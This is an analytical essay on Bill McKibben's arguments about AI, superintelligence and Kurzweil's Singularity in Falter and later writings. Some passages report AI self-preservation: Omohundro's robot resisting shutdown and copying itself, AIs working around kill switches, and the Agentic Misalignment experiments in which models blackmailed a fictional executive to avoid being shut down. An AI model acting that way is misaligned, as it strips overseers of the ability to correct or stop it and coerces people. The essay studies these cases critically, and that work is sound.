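# Bill McKibben on AI and superintelligence in Falter

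## The book and its idea of a human game

*Falter: Has the Human Game Begun to Play Itself Out?* is a book by the American environmental writer Bill McKibben, which Henry Holt published in April 2019. It is mainly about climate change, but McKibben also presents artificial intelligence (AI) and human genetic engineering as threats to the human future. He became known for *The End of Nature* (1989), which he describes as the first book on climate change for a wide audience. In 2008 he helped found 350.org, an international campaign against fossil fuels, and he teaches at Middlebury College in Vermont.

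McKibben (2019) divides *Falter* into four parts and an epilogue. "The Size of the Board" describes what warming is doing to the planet. "Leverage" is largely about the people who have kept governments from acting on it, including oil executives and political donors who admired the novelist Ayn Rand. "The Name of the Game" covers AI and gene editing, and "An Outside Chance" offers two remedies, solar panels and nonviolent protest.

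Only one of the four parts of *Falter* discusses AI at length, and that part also covers gene editing. According to the City of Woodland's catalogue record, the endnotes begin on page 257, which suggests that the discussion of AI runs to a few dozen pages at most. In a review for the Green House think tank, the philosopher John Foster judges that climate remains McKibben's main concern throughout the book, and that among the new technologies McKibben worries most about the design of children.

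Two terms recur in the pages on AI. Superintelligence means a machine intellect that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. McKibben relays warnings about it from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. The Singularity is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's name for the point when technical change transforms human life and people merge with machine intelligence. He dates it to 2045.

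### What the game is

McKibben begins with several paragraphs on thatch, slate and asphalt shingles, because a roof is the most boring piece of civilization he can think of. They appear in the preface and first chapter, which Macmillan, the publisher, offers online as *An Opening Note on Hope*. Even a shingle depends on oil wells, refineries, limestone quarries, rail lines and a numbered technical standard that somebody had to write and somebody has to enforce, and anything more interesting has a longer history behind it.

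McKibben calls the whole of human activity the human game, including culture, commerce, politics, religion, sport, dinner, love and Instagram. He chose "game" because the activity has "no obvious end", by which he mainly means that it has no final goal. Its outcome doesn't matter in any cosmic sense, but it absorbs the people playing it. In an interview for Sierra's *Bill McKibben Talks About "Falter"*, he said that he had considered "human project" but dropped it because the main goal is just to keep going. A game in this sense doesn't need a winner. Clayville (2019), in *Unrigging the human game*, compares McKibben's ideal to players trying to keep a shuttlecock in the air, and his opponents to players who spike it.

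McKibben says the human game goes well "when it creates more dignity for its players" and badly when their dignity shrinks. His examples of dignity are enough calories, freedom from fear, clothes to wear and useful work. He admits that people are doing better than ever by many such measures. Eighty-five percent of adults can read. Women had more than five children each on average in 1970 and now have fewer than two and a half. War killed about 120,000 of the more than 55 million people who died in 2012. The psychologist Steven Pinker collects figures of this kind in *Enlightenment Now*. McKibben does not dispute them, but he argues that they don't forecast anything, because a person can grow stronger and richer for decades and then step in front of a bus.

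The chapter closes with what he calls two "logical imperatives". People must keep the game going, and they must keep it human.

### Leverage

Civilizations have collapsed before, and the human game continued. McKibben thinks this record is a poor guide to the present because of leverage, his word for the scale and speed of modern human power. A few decisions can now affect everyone, perhaps irreversibly.

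McKibben contrasts the present with the fall of Rome, which was a "large-ish deal" for people in the empire but did not trouble the Mayans, the Chinese or the Inuit. Distance protected them, and much of the world had never heard of Rome. Something else also grew up where the empire had been. In a connected world, a crisis reaches everybody, and there may be no untouched region from which to start again. No Roman emperor could change the acidity of the oceans, but modern consumption has quickly done so. McKibben compares the older situation to pinball, where a player who loses one ball gets another. He fears that people are now tilting the whole machine, which makes it shut off.

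McKibben grants that connection brings some stability, since everyone can hear the same scientific warnings. But he says a small number of oil executives in Houston and technology magnates in Silicon Valley and Shanghai make the key decisions. Their money also buys political influence, which he counts as further leverage.

The argument about Rome seems right. Every earlier collapse was regional, so humanity's recovery each time is weak evidence that it would recover from a global one. But McKibben's evidence for leverage is stronger for climate than for AI. The climate evidence is physical, and he can cite scientists who expect the changes to last longer than civilization has so far. In 2019 he had nothing comparable to measure for AI, and was reasoning from the growth of computing power to what it might one day do. He uses "leverage" for both the measured effect on the climate and the forecast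 about AI.

### Destruction and substitution

McKibben worries about things going "powerfully wrong and powerfully right", and his case against AI depends on the second worry. Climate change threatens the human game by ruining the planet on which people play it. AI and genetic engineering threaten it even if they work exactly as their makers intend, because something else would then take the place of the human players.

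McKibben calls robots and AI "a replacement technology" that may make people obsolete. He contrasts them with a better shingle, which keeps the rain off the same family while their life goes on much as before. He writes, "If we're not humans, then the human game makes no sense."

Machines have been replacing living workers for a long time, as McKibben himself has described. In a passage from his book *Deep Economy*, which a university class blog reprinted in *A McKibben miscellany* (2020), he writes about the steam engine that Thomas Newcomen built in 1712 to pump water out of coal mines. It did the work of five hundred horses walking in a circle. Steam went on to take over a great deal of human labor too, and the human game continued. So a replacement technology has to be more than a machine that takes over a job. The natural answer is that it has to be general, though McKibben does not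 spell this out in the opening chapter. An engine took over some kinds of work and left people free to move to others, whereas a machine that could do every kind of work better would leave them no other work to move to. If that is what he means, the line between a shingle and a replacement technology depends on how capable AI becomes, which we can't learn from the metaphor.

Substitution also covers both gene editing, which would alter the players, and AI, which would outdo them while leaving their bodies and minds as they are. The remark that the game makes no sense "if we're not humans" fits the altered players well, but a person whom a machine can beat at everything is still human. To apply the argument to AI, McKibben needs the further premise that people lose something essential when machines surpass them. He supplied it in a Scientific American interview, *Environmental Thinker Bill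 McKibben Sounds Warning on Technology*, where he said that even an AI that works properly would end up supplanting humans "as the measure of meaning in the world".

McKibben connects these technologies to the climate through a parallel between nature and human nature. In a passage Foster quotes from page 136 of the book, he writes that if burning fossil fuel without restraint was enough to "fundamentally change nature", then the unchecked technological power of Silicon Valley "may well be enough to fundamentally challenge human nature". He is less certain about Silicon Valley than about fossil fuel, which is appropriate because the analogy provides no evidence about AI. It does show that an industry can transform something everyone took to be fixed while most people are paying attention to other things. McKibben also cites his own record. When *Scientific American* asked whether he was being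 alarmist, he replied that people had said so for years about climate change, and that he wished they had been right. His record is a fair reason to listen to him, but it is little evidence that he is right about AI.

### The earlier case in *Enough*

McKibben told *Sierra* that he had started thinking along these lines before *Falter* came out in 2019, while writing *Enough: Staying Human in an Engineered Age* (2003). The description of *Enough* on his website already outlines the parallel. *The End of Nature* dealt with the harm people do to their environment, and *Enough* turned to inventions that might alter how people relate to themselves.

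McKibben's main target was genetic engineering. In a passage reprinted in *A McKibben miscellany*, he imagines parents who have bought genetic improvements for their daughter. At sixteen she is happy, but she cannot tell whether she is falling in love for the first time or an artificial chromosome is raising her serotonin. If her parents also paid for extra intelligence, she cannot trust her own doubts: "She won't be sure if even the questions are hers."

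The second chapter of *Enough* was also about AI and robotics. Oregon State University's *Discussion Questions for McKibben Introduction, Chapters 1 and 2* shows that it covered what Kurzweil and the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec promised to replace people with, and why the chess champion Garry Kasparov was afraid of the computer Deep Blue. McKibben found it ironic that genetic engineers were trying to add IQ and memory to human beings while robotics engineers were "making sure we'll be surpassed". Gunning (2003), in her review of the book, quotes the question he drew from this: "What, in other words, are we being enhanced for?"

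The remaining chapters are about where to stop. McKibben proposed a criterion for judging the next "dose" of technology and discussed historical cases in which societies had held back. Accounts differ on how much he wanted to stop. In *Enough already*, a hostile review, Bailey wrote that McKibben wanted to halt biotechnology, nanotechnology and robotics "in their tracks". The jacket copy, which the website 2think reproduces under the title *Enough*, is milder, saying that people can draw a line and still enjoy the fruits of what they have learned. The milder reading fits what McKibben later said about genetics. He told Scientific American that fertility clinics can already screen embryos for genetic disease, so nobody needs to go on to "improve" a child. That is a definite line that a clinic could follow. He did not draw a similar line for AI in either of the 2019 interviews.

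### Whether the game has rules

A demand to keep the game human is useful only if people can tell when it no longer is. Foster thinks McKibben is "muddled, at least on the surface" about this. On page 17 McKibben says the game has no rules, although a game must have them. Yet on page 10 he says the game goes well when it creates dignity, and Foster thinks "going well" can only mean that people are playing by the rules.

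The opening chapter supports the charge more strongly than Foster's quotations do. Early on, McKibben writes that the game's lack of an ultimate aim "doesn't mean it lacks rules, or at least an aesthetic". Some pages later he complains that the rules "have been rigged to favor some and damage others". In the last paragraph he claims to have already said that the game "has no rules and no end", which is nearly the opposite of what he had said.

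Foster himself offers a way to repair the damage. Football needs a flattish pitch that stays where it is, and players who don't bring automatic weapons onto it, because an armed match might well reach a result but would no longer be football. On this account, people keep the human game going by looking after the pitch, and keep it human by respecting the limits that define it. Dignity is then best understood as the "aesthetic", a measure of how well people play. Here Foster seems to conflate obeying the rules with playing well, since a team can obey every rule and still play dreadful football.

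The difference between the game going well and the game staying human matters a good deal for AI. A well-run world of capable machines might provide more of what McKibben counts as dignity, such as calories, clothing and freedom from fear, and of the things he lists only useful work is plainly in danger. By his measure, the game could be going better than ever while machines took it over. His objection to AI therefore has to rest on the demand to keep the game human, and he never says in the first chapter which limits make it human.

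His reviewers have suggested candidates. Clayville points to biological sameness, which lets people understand their ancestors and feel for their contemporaries. She thinks both gene editing and AI threaten it, but it is hard to see how AI would if it leaves human biology alone. The economist Herman Daly (2019), in his review of *Falter*, draws on C. S. Lewis's argument in *The Abolition of Man* that anyone who sets out to remake humanity needs some standard of "better". The remakers can take that standard from inherited morality and remain bound by it, or they can step outside that morality and have only their own wants to go by. In the second case, "mankind's" power over nature becomes the power of some people over others. This argument applies directly to the designers of children, but it applies to the builders of AI only to the extent that their machines come to shape what people value.

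Daly also rejects the phrase "logical imperative", because nothing in logic forbids extinction, and wanting the present world to last as long as possible is an ethical judgment. McKibben comes close to conceding this. He writes that children being born now may feel the loss less sharply, since they won't miss what they never knew, any more than people today grieve for the dinosaurs, and that one can be philosophical about anything from far enough away. But he says this is more philosophy than he can manage, and that for him the loss would be the largest conceivable tragedy. This expresses an attachment that most readers probably share, but it gives him little to say to someone like Kurzweil, who looks forward to seeing the players change.

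## The warnings about superintelligence

Other writers fear that the machines Kurzweil looks forward to would get rid of people, and McKibben also repeats that warning in *Falter*. The warning doesn't depend on dignity or on deciding which limits make the game human, because human extinction would end the game altogether.

In a 2019 review, *Publishers Weekly* quotes McKibben's central claim that an AI able to improve itself would "soon outstrip our ability to control it". The reviewer adds that such an AI might eventually consider human life unnecessary. Lifeclub's *Falter Summary and Review* gives more detail and useful examples, but the wording is not McKibben's and may be more confident than his.

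### Bostrom and Musk

The warnings became famous in 2014, when Bostrom, then at Oxford, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes it as a dense book that still became a best-seller. *Apocalypse A.I.*, by the science writer Michael Shermer, collects what well-known people said around that time. Musk tweeted that Bostrom's book was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The cosmologist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", and Bill Gates of Microsoft said he was concerned too.

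These people's warnings aren't independent of one another. Musk's tweet recommended Bostrom's book, so the two men mostly make the same argument. Musk, who later built AI systems himself, brought the argument more attention but didn't add new evidence.

Bostrom is also an odd ally for McKibben. According to Tom Ough's chapter *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and by 2001 he was writing that machine intelligence might keep humanity from reaching a transhuman future. He feared losing a future that McKibben doesn't want. This difference doesn't weaken the argument, because they can still agree that superintelligence is dangerous.

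### The argument, step by step

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Machines will come to exceed people in general ability, and not only at single tasks such as chess.
2. A machine that can improve itself will speed up, because each improvement makes it better at finding the next one.
3. Such a machine will outrun people's ability to correct it, restrain it or switch it off.
4. Its goals need not include human welfare.
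5. So it may do people great harm.

The idea of runaway self-improvement is older than Bostrom. The mathematician I. J. Good called it an "intelligence explosion", according to an Arc Magazine review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

The premise about goals tends to puzzle people most, because it is not obvious why a machine would want to hurt anybody. Lifeclub's digest gives the example of a highly capable AI whose only goal is to make as many copies of itself as possible. Taking over every other AI system in the world would help, but people would object and try to stop it. The AI could work this out in advance and would then remove people because they are an obstacle to making copies, without hating anyone.

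The researcher Steve Omohundro used a similar example in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and would break into other machines to copy itself. This is a better example because it doesn't assume that anyone made the mistake of building a machine whose whole purpose is to multiply; the robot copies itself only as a means of winning at chess.

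Bostrom's best-known example follows the same pattern. Ough describes an AI given the task of improving the output of a paper-clip factory, and the *NZ Herald* reports that Bostrom, telling the story to an audience in Santa Fe, ended with a "bubble of paper clips spreading through the universe". *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014) explains that he meant the example to counter people's tendency to picture a superintelligence as an especially clever math nerd with roughly human concerns.

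All three stories show that a harmless-sounding goal is compatible with terrible behavior. They assume, without giving any reason, that people will build a machine powerful enough to act this way and couldn't stop it if they did.

### The dates and the speeds

The striking numbers in Lifeclub's digest are less reliable. The digest says that a survey of hundreds of AI experts put the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match or beat people across a broad range of tasks) between 2040 and 2075. Those dates match a survey that Bostrom ran with the philosopher Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013, to which about 170 people replied. Their median answer gave human-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by some point in the 2040s and a 90 percent chance by 2075. So 2040 was near the middle of the experts' expectations, not the earliest date. McKibben's own summary was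 closer to this. In Democracy Now!'s interview *Bill McKibben* (2019), he said that scientists expected machines to outthink people in "the next 10, 20, 30 years".

The other number is how fast an AI could improve. According to Lifeclub, it could go from the intelligence of a four-year-old to being 170,000 times smarter than a human in two and a half hours. The same figures appear in *The AI Revolution*, a 2015 essay by the blogger Tim Urban, where they are part of a story and not based on any measurement. Urban imagines a machine that reaches the level of a four-year-old, unifies physics within the hour and becomes 170,000 times more intelligent than a human 90 minutes later.

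Lifeclub supports the claim about speed by pointing out that signals travel a million times faster in a computer than between neurons. But that comparison covers only components, and an AI improving itself might also need new data, new chips and experimental results, some of which would take time to obtain however fast its signals were.

### What McKibben believed in 2019

It is hard to tell how much of this McKibben accepted. He told *Scientific American* of the disaster scenarios, "Maybe they're true, maybe they're not." But he was much firmer in *Why climate activist Bill McKibben is concerned about AI and genetic engineering* (Heim, 2019), an interview for the *Christian Century*. Asked what could go wrong with AI, he said that machines programmed to get better and better "will soon outstrip our ability to control them", and asked why anyone should think they would have our best interests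 at heart.

These two statements are compatible, because losing control of a machine is different from being harmed by it, and McKibben could have been sure about the first and undecided about the second. But three months after the *Christian Century* interview, he was undecided about control too. In The Intercept's *Bill McKibben on How Climate Crises and New Technologies Will Change ...* (2019), he said that fears of smart robots and programs getting out of hand "may or may not be real", and that they worried him less than the assault on human meaning. When Sierra asked him what the big danger of AI was, he didn't mention loss of control.

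From the interviews, McKibben seems to have found the argument plausible enough to pass on without ever deciding whether it was right. On Democracy Now!, he added a question of his own, asking what people need to do that is worth running this kind of risk. The question is reasonable to ask even of someone who thinks the risk is fairly small.

### The Microsoft chatbot

McKibben offered Heim one piece of evidence. He said that AI programs on social media were already making decisions that threatened to get out of control, and that Microsoft had had to shut down a chatbot because conversations with users had turned it into "a misogynist racist". The chatbot was Tay, which Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users set out to make it produce offensive messages.

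Tay is decent evidence that a system which learns from its surroundings can behave in ways its makers did not intend or foresee. This has some bearing on the premise about goals. But Tay was not very capable, and it did not improve itself in the sense the argument depends on. It picked up bad language that people were feeding it. Microsoft then switched it off, which makes Tay an example of people keeping control of a machine rather than losing it.

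Someone who accepts the argument could fairly reply that Tay was easy to switch off because it was weak, but then the example isn't evidence about strong systems. The same problem affects the remedy in Lifeclub's digest, a fail-safe switch that can turn an AI off "before it becomes too smart". The digest compares this to safeguards meant to keep automated trading from crashing the stock market, but a trading program doesn't anticipate the switch and work around it, whereas the AI in the copying story would. The switch is useful only if people know when to press it and do so early.

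### How much the second-hand sources matter

*Kirkus Reviews* (2019) found McKibben less persuasive on AI and gene editing than on climate, mainly because he relied on newspapers and popular magazines rather than peer-reviewed studies.

This criticism is damaging to the numbers. As writers repeat one another, a survey result loses its probabilities and an invented scenario starts to look like an estimate. It also matters that McKibben writes about AI as a reporter, not a specialist. He can draw on thirty years of reading the science when climate experts disagree, but on AI he has to choose whom to trust.

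McKibben's sourcing weakens the argument less than the reviewer suggests. No peer-reviewed experiment in 2019 could have shown what a superintelligence would do, because there wasn't one to study. The argument is a chain of reasoning, so its strength depends on its premises, not on where McKibben read it. He could have cited more scholarly versions, such as Bostrom's book, published by Oxford University Press, or *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), which discussed the book in the academic journal *Futures*. Better footnotes would have led readers to the objections sooner, but they would not have settled whether the premises are true.

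### Pinker's objection

Steven Pinker, whose optimism McKibben argues against at the start of *Falter*, attacked the premise about general ability in a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on Aaronson's blog. Pinker argued that if "superintelligence" means a very high IQ score, machines have had it since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could already recall strings of digits far better than any human. He added that this ability does not help to drive a car or cure cancer, and that it makes no sense to ask for the IQ of a language model such as GPT-3.

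Pinker also doubted that anyone would want a general machine. In his view, an engineer can build the best possible translator or dishwasher-emptier, and only someone who thinks of intelligence as "some all-powerful elixir" would care whether the best driving program would also make a good babysitter.

Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, a review of Bostrom's book, starts from a similar worry but reaches a different conclusion. The reviewer grants that nobody quite knows what "intelligence" means, which makes forecasts very uncertain, but notes that most experts still expected strong machine intelligence before the end of the century.

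The best reply to Pinker is to stop treating intelligence as a single scale. In Arc Magazine's summary, Yudkowsky and Soares expect artificial minds that are better and faster than people "along many economically and strategically important fronts". This requires machines to beat people at tasks such as writing software, doing research and planning, each of which can be checked separately without giving a machine an IQ. AI companies have also since built general systems and sold them to a great many customers, which answers the question of whether anyone would want one. Pinker's objection still works against "170,000 times smarter", which means nothing without a scale on which to multiply.

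### Evidence since 2019

One measured case of self-improvement, from 2025, involved AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which the company's Gemini language models propose changes to computer code and automatic tests pick out the ones that work. The company reported that AlphaEvolve had found a faster way to do one of the calculations used in training Gemini itself, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent.

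This supports the premise that AI can speed up its own development, but it is a long way from two and a half hours. People chose the problem and wrote the tests, so the machine was not rewriting itself alone. The premise also requires each improvement to make the next one easier to find, and a single saving of 1 percent can't show that.

Some well-known evidence on control comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published in 2025. Its researchers gave models from several developers access to the email of a fictional company. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive meant to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose him unless he called off the shutdown, and some wrote in their reasoning that this was unethical before they did it. Instructions not to do such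 things made the blackmail rarer but did not end it.

This is much better evidence than Tay, because nobody was telling the models what to say. It suggests that an AI can recognize that an action is harmful and take it anyway, which is close to what we would expect if the premise about goals is true. It is weaker evidence that people will lose the ability to stop such systems. The researchers invented the company and the executive, and deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being shut down. When they published, they knew of no such case in real use.

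### "Pull the plug"

McKibben (2026) takes a harder line in *A human environmentalism*, an essay published on October 6. He writes that serious people, many of whom work at the leading AI companies or recently quit, are convinced that AI has a "non-trivial chance" of killing most or all of humanity in the coming months or years. He adds that Gates thinks it would be "pretty hard" for AI to kill everyone, and that Gates's best guess is a billion deaths. McKibben considers these good reasons to "pull the plug on this technology", to the extent that people still can.

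McKibben still relies on others here. The Gates figure comes from a web page about a new book by the journalist Garrison Lovely. But he now treats the uncertainty differently. In 2019 he treated the disaster scenarios as something that might or might not be true, and moved on to the loss of meaning, which he still discusses at greater length. In 2026 he says that anything which "realistically threatens" the deaths of billions should be unconscionable, so a serious possibility is enough for him to condemn it.

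That seems a better way to handle the question, since nobody waits for proof that a building will collapse before leaving it. But it depends heavily on the word "realistically". A one-in-ten chance of catastrophe would surely justify giving up a very useful technology, but a one-in-a-million chance would not, so the case depends on estimates that McKibben takes from other people. It also depends on what people would lose by stopping. He had given part of his answer on Democracy Now! in 2019, when he rejected the idea that people need AI to deal with climate change. He said they already had good solar panels, wind turbines and batteries, and that the human brain "as currently constructed" was perfectly capable of the job.

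## Kurzweil's Singularity and the loss of meaning

Ray Kurzweil thinks people will soon move beyond the human brain in its current form. He invented a reading machine for the blind and a synthesizer that could imitate orchestral instruments, and Google hired him in 2012 as a director of engineering. McKibben asks what could be worth the risk of building superintelligence, and Kurzweil's answer is that he expects it to give people far better minds and far longer lives. McKibben's main reply is that this would be a loss even if it worked.

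### What Kurzweil predicts

Kurzweil bases these forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he writes that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. His main evidence is the price of computing. When he wrote the book, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had in 2005, after inflation. Over roughly eighteen years, that is a doubling about every sixteen months, which matches the rate he gives elsewhere in the book.

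Kurzweil derives a timetable from this trend. He predicts that by 2029 an AI will pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which it has to converse by text so well that nobody can tell it from a person. He first made that prediction in 1999. During the 2030s, he expects people to connect the upper layers of their brains to computers in the cloud, and by 2045 this will have extended their minds "many millions-fold". He uses "Singularity" as a metaphor for a change so great that people with today's brains cannot comprehend what comes afterward, and does not claim that progress will become infinite.

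*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) presents the law of accelerating returns as Kurzweil's proof that the Singularity is inevitable. Kurzweil is more guarded in the introduction to his 2024 book, where he writes that "our very survival is in question" if people fail to meet the challenges on the way.

Kurzweil also expects people to stop dying of old age. According to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, he thinks medicine will begin to reach "longevity escape velocity" this decade, adding more than a year to people's lives for every year that passes. A later step is mind uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer so that it outlives the body. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) calls himself a "patternist". He says that the particles in his brain and body change within weeks but the pattern continues. If a person is a pattern, a different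 material could carry it, and he compares this to a picture file that looks the same on a floppy disk and a flash drive.

The price trend is the best-supported part of Kurzweil's argument. His 2029 date also looks much less eccentric than it did in 1999, now that mathematicians are protesting about machines that solve their problems for them. But his later forecasts depend on much more than cheap computing. In The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg*, the science writer Sam Kean points out that tomatoes still take time to grow and that a drug designed on a computer still needs testing in living bodies. Kurzweil proposes wiring brains to computers with billions of tiny robots in the bloodstream, which nobody has yet built. His comparison of a mind to a picture file is also troubling. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so an uploaded mind might continue while the original person died.

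### A hundred pills a day

When Heim asked McKibben which of his meetings with people working on life extension stood out, he chose the one with Kurzweil, whom he has known for years. McKibben said Kurzweil takes "something like 110 pills a day" because he believes that if he can stay alive for another ten years or so, AI will be good enough that he can download his mind and won't have to die.

Sources differ on how many pills Kurzweil takes. Jim Schley, reviewing *Falter*, quotes him telling McKibben "about a hundred". PRI's The World (2013) reports that he told the BBC about 150. A Scientific American article describes an earlier program, devised by Kurzweil and a doctor, Terry Grossman, that included 250 supplements a day and weekly intravenous drips. Kurzweil may have changed his regimen. In all the accounts, his plan is to live long enough for the technology to arrive.

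McKibben told Heim that "you might think this guy is a crank" if Kurzweil didn't have such a senior job at Google. The job suggests that wealthy people take Kurzweil seriously, though it isn't evidence that he is right about death. Some of them have spent money on similar hopes. The New Republic's *Inside the Tech Industry's Obsession With Immortality* reports that Google's co-founder Larry Page put $750 million into Calico, a laboratory for anti-aging research. Prospect's *Billionaires want to abolish death* adds that the investor Peter Thiel has put millions into longevity companies, and that Jeff Bezos and Yuri Milner backed Altos Labs, which hopes to extend life well into the hundreds of years. For people who die too early to benefit, the Arizona company Alcor freezes bodies and brains in the hope that somebody will later work out how to revive them.

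The Ringer (2017) describes the wider movement, transhumanism, as a desire to use technology to enhance and eventually transcend the mortal body. *Blank and Pitiless* (Frodeman, 2020) explains that some transhumanists want much longer and healthier lives in human bodies, while others want to leave biology behind and become a form of AI. The distinction matters for judging McKibben because someone could welcome twenty more healthy years and still find uploading absurd or horrible.

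Herman Daly thinks the pursuit of the Singularity is a substitute religion. In his review of *Falter*, he compares the Singularity to the Second Coming and uploading to the resurrection, with people's frozen heads kept in storage to await both. He finds it odd that people who ridicule religious belief as naive have rebuilt it as "an eternal digital heaven on earth", and he asks who would live there, since a world without death would soon be overpopulated. Daly notes that McKibben doesn't take this criticism further, but doesn't blame him, because the topic is daunting.

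Other writers make the same comparison. The Scientific American article calls Kurzweil's hope a "secular Second Coming". In *An Apocalypse of Self-Abdication*, an excerpt from *You Are Not a Gadget*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier calls the Singularity "an apocalyptic idea". The philosopher Steve Fuller openly embraces the religious goal. According to Frodeman, he will accept either kind of transhumanism as long as it leads to *theosis*, or becoming divine.

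The comparison explains why the idea attracts people, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are false. Kurzweil has given a date by which a machine will pass the Turing test and bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules agreed in advance. Believers in the Second Coming don't usually commit to a test like this. Daly's reading fits uploading better, because nobody could check from outside whether a perfect copy was the same person. The copy would insist that it was even if it wasn't, so anyone who paid for the procedure would need something close to faith.

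### If the technology works

The objection from meaning is McKibben's argument that AI would drain human life of meaning even if it worked safely and as intended. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Much of the meaning in a human life comes from limits, and from what people do themselves to push against them.
2. AI that works as its makers intend would remove those limits, or do the pushing for people.
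3. So the success of AI would take away much of that meaning, and people would no longer be the measure of it.

In a 2019 interview with Sierra about the danger of AI, McKibben said that people already talk a little about what happens "when no one has a job". He wanted them to talk about an "almost philosophical danger", a world in which being human is no longer special or interesting. This objection is separate from the fears of losing jobs and of losing control of a superintelligence, because it would still apply if a government paid everyone a generous income and the machines were perfectly obedient.

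In the same answer he said that humans are "more interesting than any computer program will ever be". If that is true, it is hard to see how AI could make them uninteresting. Perhaps he meant that people would stop noticing how interesting they are, but that is a worry about attention and habit, and a more modest claim than the one about meaning.

In his October 2026 essay, McKibben traces the objection back to *The End of Nature*, where he wrote in 1989, "Nature's independence is its meaning; without it there is nothing but us." Apart from the damage it did, climate change saddened him because it made people the only force on the planet. The parallel with AI is a little awkward, because a superintelligence would be another force on the planet, possibly a very independent one. The two complaints fit together only if he values the experience of meeting a limit, whether it comes from wild nature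 or from people's own bodies and minds.

### The engineered child

McKibben's fullest illustration of the loss of meaning concerns genes rather than AI. It is the engineered girl from *Enough* who cannot account for her own happiness. When he retold the story to Heim, she was thirteen and could not tell whether "her design stack has kicked in". In an excerpt from *Enough* on his website, McKibben goes further and writes that her parents have taken away the only chance she still had of giving her life a meaning. In a 2003 essay for the *Christian Century*, he chose a case closer to his own faith, asking readers to imagine being a child whose parents had engineered them for piety. Such a child would have reason to wonder whether their prayers were really their own.

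The obvious difficulty is that every child's temperament comes partly from genes the child did not pick. An ordinary cheerful thirteen-year-old can't tell whether good news or serotonin is making her happy either. So the harm of engineering a child's temperament has to come from somebody else choosing it and from the child being unable to undo the choice. McKibben makes the second point in *Falter*, where he says a person can stop taking Prozac but can't turn off an engineered dopamine receptor.

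Neither point applies easily to AI, because AI doesn't alter the brain's chemistry and, for now, a user can close it. The second half of the story applies much better. Four or five years later the parents return to the clinic with more money, and the technology has improved. They order a second child with more muscle and a few more IQ points, and the first becomes an outdated model, "like an iPhone 6". She has lost her standing only because something better has come along, and McKibben fears that AI will do this to everyone.

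### Cartoons and theorems

By 2026 McKibben could draw his example from AI instead of genetics. In "A human environmentalism" he writes that people "have been defined by our limitations, and our struggles against them", and that removing those limitations would be "a tragic mistake". The most trivial example he can think of is language models that produced imitation *New Yorker* cartoons in the style of artists such as Emily Flake and added the artists' signatures.

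Jason Adam Katzenstein, who has drawn for the magazine since 2014, saw this as an attempt to "deal a death blow to labor". McKibben agrees, but he thinks the deeper loss is that a small, delightful human activity is passing to "something else". He used to work at the magazine and knew many of the cartoonists, including his late friend Ed Koren, and just thinking of Koren could make him chuckle. He admits that the world would go on much the same without their drawings. He also describes a program that keeps offering to write his letters. He refuses because "the point is the doing", even though he would produce more letters with its help.

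Katzenstein's complaint and McKibben's are harder to separate than McKibben suggests. The cartoonists made a living from their wit, which gave them the time to draw. If magazines stop paying, some people will still draw for pleasure, but far fewer will spend thirty years getting good at it.

His more important example is *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a letter published in September 2026 by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. McKibben quotes its description of mathematics as "a miniature version of humanity", whose most precious resources are "students and ideas". Years of training used to produce understanding and new questions as well as answers. AI systems can increasingly produce the answers directly, and McKibben says Claude "or whatever" was "just bulldozing through all of that".

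The letter strongly supports the claim that a result isn't the only point of the work, since it comes from people who have produced some of the best results in mathematics. But it supports McKibben only partly. The mathematicians object to AI because it delivers theorems without the understanding they want. If AI systems taught so well that students understood more mathematics than before, much of that complaint would go away, but McKibben's would remain because the students would still be deprived of the struggle.

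### Chess, Everest and malaria

Chess is a useful test because machines overtook people at it long ago. Kurzweil notes in his 2005 book that Garry Kasparov scorned computer chess in 1992 and lost to a computer five years later. People kept playing. Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022, and fans still follow championship matches between players whom a phone program could beat. Tournament organizers forbid players to consult such programs, so players at the board have the same limits as before.

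This supports McKibben's premise that doing things ourselves matters, and it counts against his premise that AI removes the limits. A machine that plays better takes nothing away from a player who doesn't use it. McKibben also fails to distinguish between computers becoming the standard for an activity and the activity losing its meaning. In chess, computers have replaced grandmasters as the measure of a good move, and commentators check their opinions against computer analysis, yet the game still means a great deal to the people who play it.

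It doesn't mean as much to all of them. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the board game Go, lost a match to DeepMind's AlphaGo program in 2016 and retired three years later. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". The loss McKibben describes is real for some people, probably most of all for those who cared about being the best.

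Kurzweil himself wonders whether anyone will bother to climb Mount Everest once virtual reality can supply the view and the wind, or whether "the danger was part of the attraction all along". Kean answers that danger was always at least half of the attraction and the challenge was the rest, so climbers will keep climbing. He is surely right about the climbers, and his answer again suggests that people can keep a limit they value by declining the shortcut.

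McKibben's own metaphor of the human game supports the same conclusion, since games seem to survive the arrival of better players fairly well. His best reply would be that most of life is not like chess. Patients need a correct diagnosis in a way that nobody needs the result of a chess match, and a doctor who insisted on working unaided when a machine was more accurate would be harming them for the sake of her own fulfillment. People who do such work may lose the satisfaction of being needed, but it would be wrong for them to protect it by refusing the machine's help.

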